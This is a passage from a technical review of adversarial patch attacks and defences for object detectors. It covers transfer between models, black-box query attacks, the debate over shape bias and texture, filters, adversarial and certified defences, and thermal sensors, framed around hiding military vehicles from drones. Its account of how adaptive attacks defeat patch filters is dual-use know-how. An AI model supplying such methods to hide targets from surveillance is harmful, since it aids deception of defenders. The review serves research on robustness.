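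Real models share some weaknesses but not others. Du and colleagues note from earlier work that patterns computed on YOLOv2 transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN, and vice versa, although both transfer well to single-shot detectors. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two closely related segmentation models that differ mainly in their image encoder, one convolutional and the other a transformer. Against each model, a decal computed on the other had roughly half the effect, or less, of a decal computed on the target itself. Against the convolutional model, the decal computed on it beat the control by 15.2 points and the one computed on the transformer by 6.0. Against the transformer, the decal computed on it beat the control by 5.6 points and the one computed on the convolutional model by 3.2.

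An ensemble attack computes one pattern on several models, usually by adding up their losses. This favours changes that work on all of them, which are more likely to work on another model too. Brown and colleagues' toaster patches, computed on four networks and tested on a fifth, worked but had to be larger. The roof decal was computed on SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet. It transferred strongly to DeepLabv3 but hardly at all to the three detectors other than RetinaNet, so including one detector in the ensemble was not enough to fool detectors in general.

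*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison. It tested 23 attacks, most of them on 48 detectors, in a driving simulator that kept camera positions, weather and light the same for every attack. Success was measured as the proportional loss of recall, so an attack that cuts the share of vehicles a detector finds from 90% to 45% scores 50%.

The strongest vehicle camouflage, ACTIVE, exceeded 70% against some detectors, while other vehicle attacks never passed 20%. Most attacks on people also stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle patterns did better because their designers computed them in three dimensions, whereas most patterns for people were flat. Most vehicle attacks worked poorly against newer detectors, including the YOLO series, but a detector's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its resistance to attack.

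Many of the attacks also did worse than in their original papers, which the team attributes to stronger detectors and harder viewing conditions. Even these lower rates may overstate the attacks' effect, because the team compared each pattern with an ordinary vehicle or person, so the rates include the effect of having any unusual surface.

### Attacking through the answers alone

An attacker who can't see inside a model may still be able to send it images and read its confidence scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchBandit, a method that uses this access. It chooses a promising position in the image, tries many small random changes to the patch there and records how each affects the score. It then adjusts the patch towards the changes that lowered the score most, which gives an estimate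 of the gradient without access to the weights. When progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

A success required the confidence for the image's most prominent object to fall by at least 0.25 and end at 0.10 or lower.

| Detector | Success rate | Median patch size, share of image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| YOLOS, a transformer | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

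Elsewhere the paper gives medians of 49 queries for YOLOv5 and 8 for Faster R-CNN. Each larger figure is exactly one more than 22 times the corresponding smaller one, so the smaller figures probably count rounds of 22 queries. The paper also gives an average drop in confidence of only 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which doesn't fit a success rate near 90% when every success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

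MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no results for an unoptimised patch of the same size, and their method favours positions on or near the object, so some successes may come from the patch simply covering the object. The method also makes a new patch for each image, which suits someone editing files, but a truck needs one pattern that works in every frame of a drone's video. The attacker would also need a copy of the drone's software that returns confidence scores.

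Their printed test consisted of four photographs of bottles, taken from 40 to 54 centimetres away. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair in one and a television monitor in another. It still labelled two new bottles correctly, but drew the box in the wrong place. At that range the camera records the pattern in fine detail, so the test doesn't show whether the attack works from farther away.

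### A trial that could decide the question

No overhead test so far, including the one with the wrapped Peugeot, has combined a printed control, real photographs, unfamiliar models and enough independent trials. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about 100 usable pairs of photographs from a fixed rig would distinguish a 12.1% success rate from zero, and they propose then testing a full-sized vehicle outdoors. If 100 independent trials all failed, the upper limit on the success rate would fall from 13.3% to 3%.

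That would still be too few to compare the pattern with a control. Suppose a random print hides a truck on 5% of drone passes and a computed one on 12%. A trial would need about 250 passes with each print for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Confirming a margin as small as the 2.6 points against YOLOv8n would take about 1,100. Successive video frames wouldn't count as separate passes.

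The vehicle would have to go through the same tests bare, in plain film, in a random print and in the computed print, on the same day and in random order. The researchers would compute the pattern on one group of models, test it on others, including recent detectors, and report the results by the vehicle's width in pixels. If the computed print clearly outperformed the random one on unfamiliar models, at the image sizes that surveillance drones record, that would answer the sceptics' main objection. If it did so only at close range, or only on the models used to compute it, the threat would be mostly limited to open-source and captured software.

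## Is reliance on texture and colour what the attacks exploit?

Success rates measure how well an attack works but don't explain why it works. If patches work because models rely on texture, training a model to use shape instead should protect it. Otherwise, the same training could increase the model's shape bias and leave it just as easy to fool.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

A patch may work by adding a false texture. The attacker would print a texture that the network strongly associates with another class, and this would outweigh the object's own texture. If so, the more a model prefers shape, the harder it should be to fool. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) gives a small demonstration with a 3D model of a dog. Changing only the dog's shape did not make a standard network classify it as a cat breed, but changing only its texture did.

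A broader explanation is that networks learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including many that people don't use. Texture would be only one of these. If so, training a model to prefer shape should change which patterns fool it, but an attacker who knows the model could still find some that work.

Finally, a patch may work by covering part of the object and making the rest look unfamiliar, in which case a random print of the same size should work as well as a computed one. Tests with printed and pasted controls have had mixed results. Random pixels reproduced little of the effect of the 2019 cardboard pattern, but most of the effect in Woo and Lee's test with car roofs. Covering may explain much of the success of attacks that only hide objects, but it can't explain why a sticker makes a network output "toaster".

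### Training pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the main case for the broader explanation. They call any number that a network can compute from an image a feature. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

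It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the label of an ordinary picture, but an attack can make it favour the wrong class. Suppose an animal's outline and a faint pattern in its fur each give a value of +1 or −1, and each matches the label in 90% of pictures. Both then have an average agreement with the label of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If small changes to the pixels can shift the outline's value by 0.2 and the fur's by 1.5, an attack reduces the agreement to 0.6 for the outline and −0.7 for the fur, so only the fur now favours the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally, because they are equally useful before the attack.

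To test whether networks use such features, the team built a training set of pictures whose labels look wrong to people, such as a dog labelled "cat". For each ordinary picture, they chose a target class, altered the picture very slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and saved it under that label. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

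With targets chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gives 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The visible objects had no relation to the labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the slight alterations.

A stricter version gave all images of the same true class the same target label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned what dogs visibly look like from these images would then classify real dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

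Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They used a network that had been adversarially trained, which means trained on attacked pictures with their correct labels. For each training picture, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until this network's final features for the two pictures matched. A new network given ordinary training on the adjusted pictures had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used a standard network to make the pictures, the new network had almost no resistance.

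The explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks that learn the same fragile patterns should fail in the same way. The team trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

### Replies to the experiment

Gabriel Goh argued in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that the alterations might have added faint traces of robust features, which resist attack, and showed that a network could learn a little from these traces when the targets were random. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the stricter version of the experiment controls for this, because its robust features point to the wrong answer.

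Nakkiran (2019), in *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'*, objected that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". He built some that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Such examples would be little use to an army without the enemy's model.

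Other papers question what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attack could exploit fragments of shape as well as texture.

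The mislabelled pictures therefore show that networks use fragile patterns, but not that those patterns are textures. The alterations to the pictures were also nearly invisible, whereas a printed patch can change a small area as much as the attacker likes. A patch may therefore overwhelm even features that are robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

### Networks trained against attacks

If attacks exploit texture, a network that resists them should rely on texture less. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with nine adversarially trained networks for each image dataset. They compared these with a standard network and an undertrained one. They included the undertrained network because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and that alone might affect the results.

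The researchers repainted the test pictures in the styles of paintings and counted only those that a network had classified correctly before the change. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures, the standard network got 7.25% right and the undertrained one 7.16%, while the adversarially trained networks got between 15% and 21%. In most of the tests, shuffling pieces of the picture lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks more than that of the standard one. Both results suggest that the adversarially trained networks depend more on shape than the standard one does.

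The largest difference was in the use of fine detail. On pictures from another collection, Caltech-256, with the fine detail removed, the standard network got 15.8% right and an adversarially trained one got 71.1%. With only the fine detail kept, the standard network got 16.5% right and the adversarially trained one got 3.6%.

Zhang and Zhu claim only a correlation between resistance to attacks and a preference for shape, and they ask whether that preference would bring resistance without adversarial training. Some of their figures suggest that the link is weak. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained against the weakest attack got 18.3% of the repainted pictures right but only 0.18% of pictures under a strong attack. The network trained against an attack eight times as strong scored 18.8% and 14.3% on the same tests, so it was much more resistant but coped only slightly better with changed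 textures. However, the more resistant networks coped better with pictures whose colour values the team had pushed to their extremes, which also removes texture.

Adversarial training probably discourages networks from using fine detail, which small changes easily corrupt, and their preference for shape is probably in part a side effect. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports results consistent with this. The robust networks preferred shape overall, but their individual units favoured neither shape nor texture strongly and mostly detected simple, low-level features.

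### Shape bias and resistance to noise and blur

Geirhos and colleagues claimed that networks with a higher shape bias are "inherently more robust" to many image distortions. Unlike attacks, distortions such as noise, blur and frost are not computed against the model, so a network that classifies foggy images well may still fail against a patch.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated shape bias from the effect of stylised training. They trained separate ResNet-18 networks on edge maps, which show an object's outlines without its surface, and on several mixtures of edges, paintings and photographs. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy under 15 kinds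 of distortion.

| Training pictures added to photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

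Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on distorted pictures. The network that coped best with distortion gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes a network robust to distortion and that shape bias is a by-product.

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, report that their more shape-biased networks also did better on distorted pictures. But they increased shape bias by altering the training pictures, so the alterations themselves could again explain the improvement.

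More recently, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, added a term to the training loss that penalised a network when its early layers responded differently to a picture and to a blurred copy of it. Average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%. Accuracy improved by about two points on blurred pictures, as expected from the method, and fell by about two on noisy ones. The team assumed that the penalty raised shape bias but did not measure shape bias or test any attacks.

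### Shape bias and resistance to attack

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) tested attacks directly in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*. They used universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any picture. Like a patch, each pattern has to work on many scenes, but it covers the whole image faintly. In this study, it changed each colour value by at most 10 out of 255.

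The team compared networks that shared one design, ResNet-50, but were trained on different pictures. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that three of them misclassified. The first row shows their errors without any attack, calculated from their accuracy on clean pictures.

| Pattern computed on | Network trained on photographs | Trained on both | Trained on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
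| No pattern | 23.9% | 25.4% | 39.8% |
| Network trained on photographs | 92.5% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| Network trained on both | 86.9% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Network trained on stylised pictures | 56.5% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

An attacker who knew the network could make it fail on about 92% of pictures, regardless of how it had been trained. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a much higher shape bias, but this gave it no protection. Co and colleagues conclude that stylised training changes which features are vulnerable without reducing the vulnerability. The broader explanation predicts this result.

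The results for transfer are more favourable to the texture explanation. The pattern computed on the network trained on photographs raised that network's error rate by 69 percentage points, but raised the stylised-only network's by less than 9. Texture reliance may therefore matter most when an attacker has to guess what model the enemy uses. However, the stylised-only network made far more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and its error rate still rose to 70% when it was attacked with a pattern computed on the network trained on both kinds of picture.

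Attacks computed separately for each picture may give a different result. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary and stylised pictures resisted such attacks better than one trained on ordinary pictures alone. The extra variety in the training pictures could explain this, as it could for distortions.

### Fine detail as a rival to shape

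In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) examined whether the level of detail that networks use could explain both their texture bias and their vulnerability to attack. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across an image, so fine texture has a high frequency and broad shapes a low one. They added noise at one range of frequencies at a time and measured how much was needed to disrupt recognition by 14 people and 76 networks.

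Noise disrupted people's recognition mainly within a band of frequencies one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. Networks with narrower bands generally had a stronger shape bias, and the band's width, centre and sensitivity together explained 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks.

Among adversarially trained networks, however, the more resistant ones had wider bands, which were even further from the human one. Subramanian and colleagues still suggested that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested this by training networks to rely on the human band, but those networks became easier to attack. Training networks to rely only on the coarsest detail made them modestly more robust.

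Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, so the network's design can't explain differences between them. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant relation to resistance to attack. Among the adversarially trained ones, resistance peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. All the most resistant networks were adversarially trained, so this peak may reflect the training rather than the balance between shape and texture. Networks that did well on pictures without fine detail also tended to resist attacks better.

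*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, presented by Hoak, Li and McDaniel in October 2025, provides the strongest recent evidence for a link. They attacked 144 models and compared the results with 105 other measures of each model. Preference for shape over texture was among the measures most closely related to resistance. But the models varied in design, and some were adversarially trained, which tends to raise both shape preference and resistance. The attacks were also very weak, changing pixel values by at most 1 out of 255. Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison is better evidence on whether shape bias itself protects a model, because it uses models of the same design and separates out the effect of adversarial training.

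### What this implies for printed patches

Reliance on texture and colour explains attacks that use misleading paint better than it explains attacks that use computed patches. Misleading paint needs no knowledge of the model. A computed patch can exploit anything the model has learned, including small pieces of outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports that standard networks depend heavily on these. Colour has some influence too, since changing the hues of the roof decal sometimes made it less effective.

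The findings about fine detail may not carry over to physical attacks. A network that ignores fine detail is harder to fool with faint changes to an image file, but a camera far from a vehicle records little fine detail. Any pattern that works at that distance must be coarse, and a network that relies on coarse detail might be no less vulnerable to it.

Co and colleagues' comparison comes closest to settling the question, but they altered image files rather than physical objects. The missing experiment is a test of the same printed patches on models that differ only in shape bias. Researchers could train several copies of one detector to similar accuracy, raising shape bias in some with stylised pictures and in others with edge maps, to separate the effect of shape bias from that of seeing varied styles. They would compute a patch for each copy, print the patches along with random ones of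 the same size, and photograph them all on the same vehicle.

If patches work by planting a false texture, the shape-biased copies should resist even the patches computed for them. If patches can exploit any predictive pattern, each copy should fail against its own patch and mostly resist patches computed for copies with a very different shape bias. If patches work by covering the vehicle, the random prints should work about as well as the computed ones.

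## Can defences, retraining and other sensors close the gap?

Raising a model's shape bias changes which patterns fool it but does not make it much harder to fool, so developers have tried to counter the attacks directly. They can erase a suspicious pattern before the detector runs, train the detector on attacked images, or build a model whose output a small patch cannot change. An army can also add other sensors or wait for more frames of video.

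### Erasing the patch

Computed patches usually have sharper changes in brightness than ordinary clothing or paint. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), published in 2019, measures how sharply pixel values change across each part of the image and smooths the parts that change most. Segment and Complete (SAC), from 2022, uses a second network to mark the pixels of a patch, extends the marked area to a full patch shape and blanks it out.

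*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared such defences on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors under attack had an average precision of 30.7% for people. SAC raised it to 60.9%, LGS to 71.6% and the best defence, NutNet, to 76.5%. SAC took 44 milliseconds per image, NutNet 71 and LGS 832. Another defence, PAD, scored almost as well as NutNet but needed about 30 seconds per image, far too long for live video.

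PAD also did worse than many of the other defences on 540 photographs of printed patches, because it often marked people as patches and erased them. Any defence that deletes suspicious areas could also delete the target.

Most of the defences failed to stop patches computed to look like dogs or cartoons, and SAC made almost no difference. But these patches were weak to begin with. Average precision was already above 70% without any defence, because the attacker had given up most of the patches' effect to make them look natural.

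### Attacks that plan for the defence

The patches in that comparison targeted only the detectors. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and computes the pattern to defeat the detector and the defence together.

Many defences have looked strong only because they deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. Suppose a filter blanks any area with a contrast above 0.2. Lowering a patch's contrast from 0.30 to 0.29 doesn't change the filter's output, so the gradient through the filter is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. But a patch with a contrast of 0.19 would pass, and the attacker can find one by running the filter normally while computing the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged. Xu, Szyller and colleagues made the same assumption about their printer.

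In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients". They found it in seven of nine recent defences for image classifiers, and broke six completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

Defences for detectors have fared little better. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on the detector Faster R-CNN. Against a patch like the 2019 cardboard one, the detector's AP was 37.3% with no defence, 57.1% with SAC and only 24.1% with LGS. An attacker can get past LGS by penalising sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which many patch designers already do. Against clothing covered in a computed pattern, AP was 3.9% with LGS and 0.3% with SAC.

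### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training has no separate filter to bypass. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where J is the loss, x a training image, y its correct label and δ any change the attacker may make. For each batch of images, the program first adjusts δ to raise the loss and then adjusts the weights to lower it. If finding each δ takes ten gradient steps, training costs about eleven times as much as usual. Li and colleagues avoided most of this cost by computing both gradients in one backward pass and reusing δ from the step before.

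Their method, PBCAT, places a patch at random inside each object's box, divides it into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise, at most 4 out of 255, to the whole image. Training on patches alone left AP at 35.4% under the cardboard-style attack, no better than ordinary training. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and then choosing squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%.

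Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with a filter called ASD. For each block of 2 by 2 pixels, with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the filter calculates three differences:

left to right: (b + d − a − c) / 2

top to bottom: (c + d − a − b) / 2

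diagonal: (a + d − b − c) / 2

A flat block gives three zeros, while a tiny checkerboard (a = d = 1, b = c = 0) gives 0, 0 and 1. The program combines the three numbers, averages the result over neighbouring blocks and blurs any area above a threshold of 0.17. It repeats this for blocks 4 and 8 pixels wide to catch coarser patterns.

An attacker can respond with a low-contrast pattern, which reduced AP to 58.8% when the filter was used with an ordinary detector. The team therefore used a detector already trained to resist faint noise, arguing that any pattern with low enough contrast to pass the filter must be a faint change. They proved only the converse, that faint changes have low contrast. A broad area of flat new paint has no contrast inside it, even if its colour is very different from the old one. The evidence for the defence therefore comes from tests against attacks, not from the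 proof.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people when the attacker planned for each defence. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues; the other rows come from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | No attack | Cardboard-style patch | Repeating pattern on clothing | Computed camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 95.9% | 24.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
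| Training on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| ASD and training on faint noise | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

The two newest methods are a large improvement and barely reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They are weakest against clothing covered all over with a pattern, the attack most like a wrapped vehicle. The results also depend on the detector. With another detector, FCOS, PBCAT scored only four points more than ordinary training against the cardboard-style patch, and ASD's AP against the camouflage clothing was 31.8%. Xiaolin Hu's group at Tsinghua University helped develop both defences and both clothing attacks, so tests by other teams would be useful.

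ASD runs the detector on four versions of each image, which increases the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. On 192 frames of real people in the patterned clothes, it reached an AP of 100%. But the clothes' designers had computed those patterns against an undefended detector. Training on faint noise alone also gave at least 99%.

### Defences with a guarantee

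A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a particular image, whatever the attacker knows. Chiang and colleagues introduced the first one for patches in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020). Their method treats every pixel under the patch as a range from 0 to 1 and computes the resulting ranges at each layer of the network. For example, if a filter computes 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂, where the patch covers x₁ and x₂ is known to be 0.4, the result must lie between −0.12 and 0.38. If the correct class still has the highest final score in the worst case, no patch in that position can change the answer.

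The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. On the small images in CIFAR-10, the method guaranteed the right answer for 51.9% of images against a patch covering 0.4% of the image, and for 30.8% against one covering 2.4%. Even so, the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that the method's guaranteed accuracy was higher than LGS's measured accuracy.

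A patch can affect most of the features in an ordinary ResNet-50. PatchGuard limits that number by using a network whose features each cover only a small part of the picture. In a BagNet whose features cover squares 17 pixels wide, starting 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 in a picture 224 pixels wide. PatchGuard then discards blocks of features that give suspiciously strong support to one class. Small features also make the network less accurate. PatchGuard classified 54.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and guaranteed the correct class for 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the picture.

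Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoided this loss by masking the image itself, which works with any classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must together cover every possible position. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the spacing s and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

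m = p + s − 1.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. This gives 36 masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch.

The program classifies the picture once under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If a patch makes the program classify a dog as a cat, most answers may be "cat", while the mask that hides the patch gives "dog". When the answers disagree, the program takes each minority answer, keeps its mask in place and adds each of the masks in turn as a second mask. If the answer stays the same under every second mask, the program returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

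The guarantee holds for any picture that the classifier would get right under every pair of masks if there were no patch. For such a picture, a mask that hides the patch always gives "dog", with or without a second mask. The first-round answers therefore can't all be "cat". A minority answer of "cat" can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back "dog". If "dog" is in the minority, it passes. The program therefore returns "dog", however the attacker designs or places the patch.

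With a vision transformer and settings for small patches, the method correctly classified about 84% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The share of pictures with a guarantee was lower for larger patches.

| Share of the picture the patch covers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

For the largest patch in the table, each mask is 130 pixels wide and two can hide nearly two thirds of the image, which helps explain why the classifier often fails. The method took 672 milliseconds per image. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but guaranteed only 44.3% accuracy against the 2% patch. The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows the patch's shape and maximum size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for classifiers that give one label per image.

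Masking works better against a sticker beside an object than against paint on the object. A truck might fill only 3% of an aerial image, so a wrap over the whole truck would count as a small patch, but a mask large enough to hide the wrap would hide the truck too. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences made for detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, against a single patch on each person. YOLOv3's AP was about 69% with either defence, compared with 78% with LGS and 87% with NutNet, neither of which offers a guarantee. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

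### Retraining as a race

If no defence stops every pattern, a defender can retrain the model whenever a new pattern appears. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated this with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They computed a patch, retrained the detector on images containing it, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated this until they had retrained the detector five times.

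The original detector's average precision (AP) for people was 59% on clean images and 52% with plain grey patches. When each retraining used only the latest patch, computed patches lowered AP by an average of 10 further points across all the rounds. With three new patches per round, a detector retrained on only the newest ones lost some of its protection against the previous round's patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss, but the retrained detectors still recovered only part of their accuracy against newer patches.

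Computing one patch took about 3.5 hours on a single graphics card, so computing time is unlikely to delay an attacker much once they have the new model. Getting that model may take much longer, perhaps until the attacker captures an updated drone. The attacker must then print the pattern and refit every vehicle. Misleading paint, such as the stripes on Russian trucks, needs no model, so the delay is the time it takes to paint the vehicles.

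The defender's slowest step may be noticing the problem, since a missed truck produces no alert. The defender then has to collect and label photographs, retrain the model, check that it hasn't got worse at other tasks and load it onto every drone. Once the update is ready, though, copying it to the drones is quicker than repainting a fleet of trucks.

Training on many kinds of patch can also prepare a defence for patterns it hasn't seen, though some defences benefit much more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC's patch finder on dozens of kinds of patch, then tested it on an "invisibility cloak" pattern that wasn't among them. Average precision (AP) rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. With the same training, another defence, Ad-YOLO, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% on that pattern.

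### Thermal cameras, radar and lidar

A printed pattern changes how a surface reflects visible light, but this has little effect on some other sensors. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off. Lidar times laser pulses to measure the distance to each point on a surface, which gives its three-dimensional shape. Radar uses radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud.

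How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two sensors' detections. Suppose a pattern makes the ordinary camera miss a vehicle 50% of the time, while a thermal camera independently misses it 20% of the time. A system that reports a vehicle when either camera detects it misses 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. A system that requires both cameras to agree misses 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time, which makes hiding easier than with the ordinary camera alone, although requiring agreement reduces false alarms.

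Other sensors are also open to attack. Corner reflectors can confuse software that reads radar images, as RAND's simulations showed, and timed laser pulses can create false lidar readings. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology has described a patch for thermal cameras that can change its pattern. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, built it from 24 cells whose emissivity, the efficiency with which a surface gives off heat, changes with a small voltage. A surface with low emissivity gives off less of its own heat and reflects more of its surroundings, so roughly

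apparent temperature = T₀ + ε × (T − T₀)

where T is the surface's temperature, T₀ that of its surroundings and ε its emissivity. The cells can change ε by 0.32. On a surface 10°C warmer than its surroundings, this changes the apparent temperature by about 3°C, close to the 2 to 3°C the team measured. If the surface and its surroundings were at the same temperature, the pattern would disappear.

In digital images, the computed pattern hid people from YOLOv5 in 81.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% for a random patch. It worked much less often against other detectors, succeeding in 49.5% of cases against the transformer DETR and 24.0% against YOLOv8. The team then made fixed versions from aluminium foil and insulating tape for people to wear, and tested them mostly at 2 to 8 metres. A general-purpose pattern succeeded in 94.5% of cases indoors, 82.4% in fields and 52.8% among buildings. Patterns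 made for a specific setting raised the success rate to 91.2% in fields and 80.4% among buildings.

According to the abstract, dynamic patches had a success rate of 91.55%, but the switchable device itself reached only 82.4% in fields and 56.3% among buildings, even with the right pattern for each setting. It therefore barely improved on the general-purpose foil. Showing the wrong pattern lowered the device's rates by about 14 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with only about 50 images per setting, and with so few, chance could explain a 14-point difference.

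These results show that a thermal camera is not a safe fallback for detecting people at close range. They are weaker evidence about vehicles, which have hot engines and exhausts. An attacker who wants to defeat a system with both visible-light and thermal cameras needs a pattern that works against both at once. Researchers have made patches that do this, but the one Chen and colleagues tested for comparison fooled their thermal detector only 21.3% of the time.

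### Ten frames of the same paint

Video seems to give the defender many more chances. If a pattern hides a truck in 50% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

But successive frames show the same paint from nearly the same position, so the misses are not independent. Suppose the conditions on half of a drone's passes suit the pattern, so that the detector misses the truck in 90% of frames, while on the other half it misses the truck in only 10%. The average is still 50%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now

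0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 17.4%,

nearly 180 times as high. In the extreme case, where the pattern works in every frame of half the passes and in no frame of the others, the chance is 50%, and extra frames don't help at all.

A second look from another direction or height is therefore more useful than a longer look from the same position. Attackers try to remove this advantage by averaging over many views when they compute a pattern, but their success varies widely with angle and distance, which suggests that this often fails.

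### GARD and SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and has since ended. It funded work on defences and produced public tools for testing them. These include Armory, which runs attacks against defended models, and APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs containing 60 kinds of printed patch.

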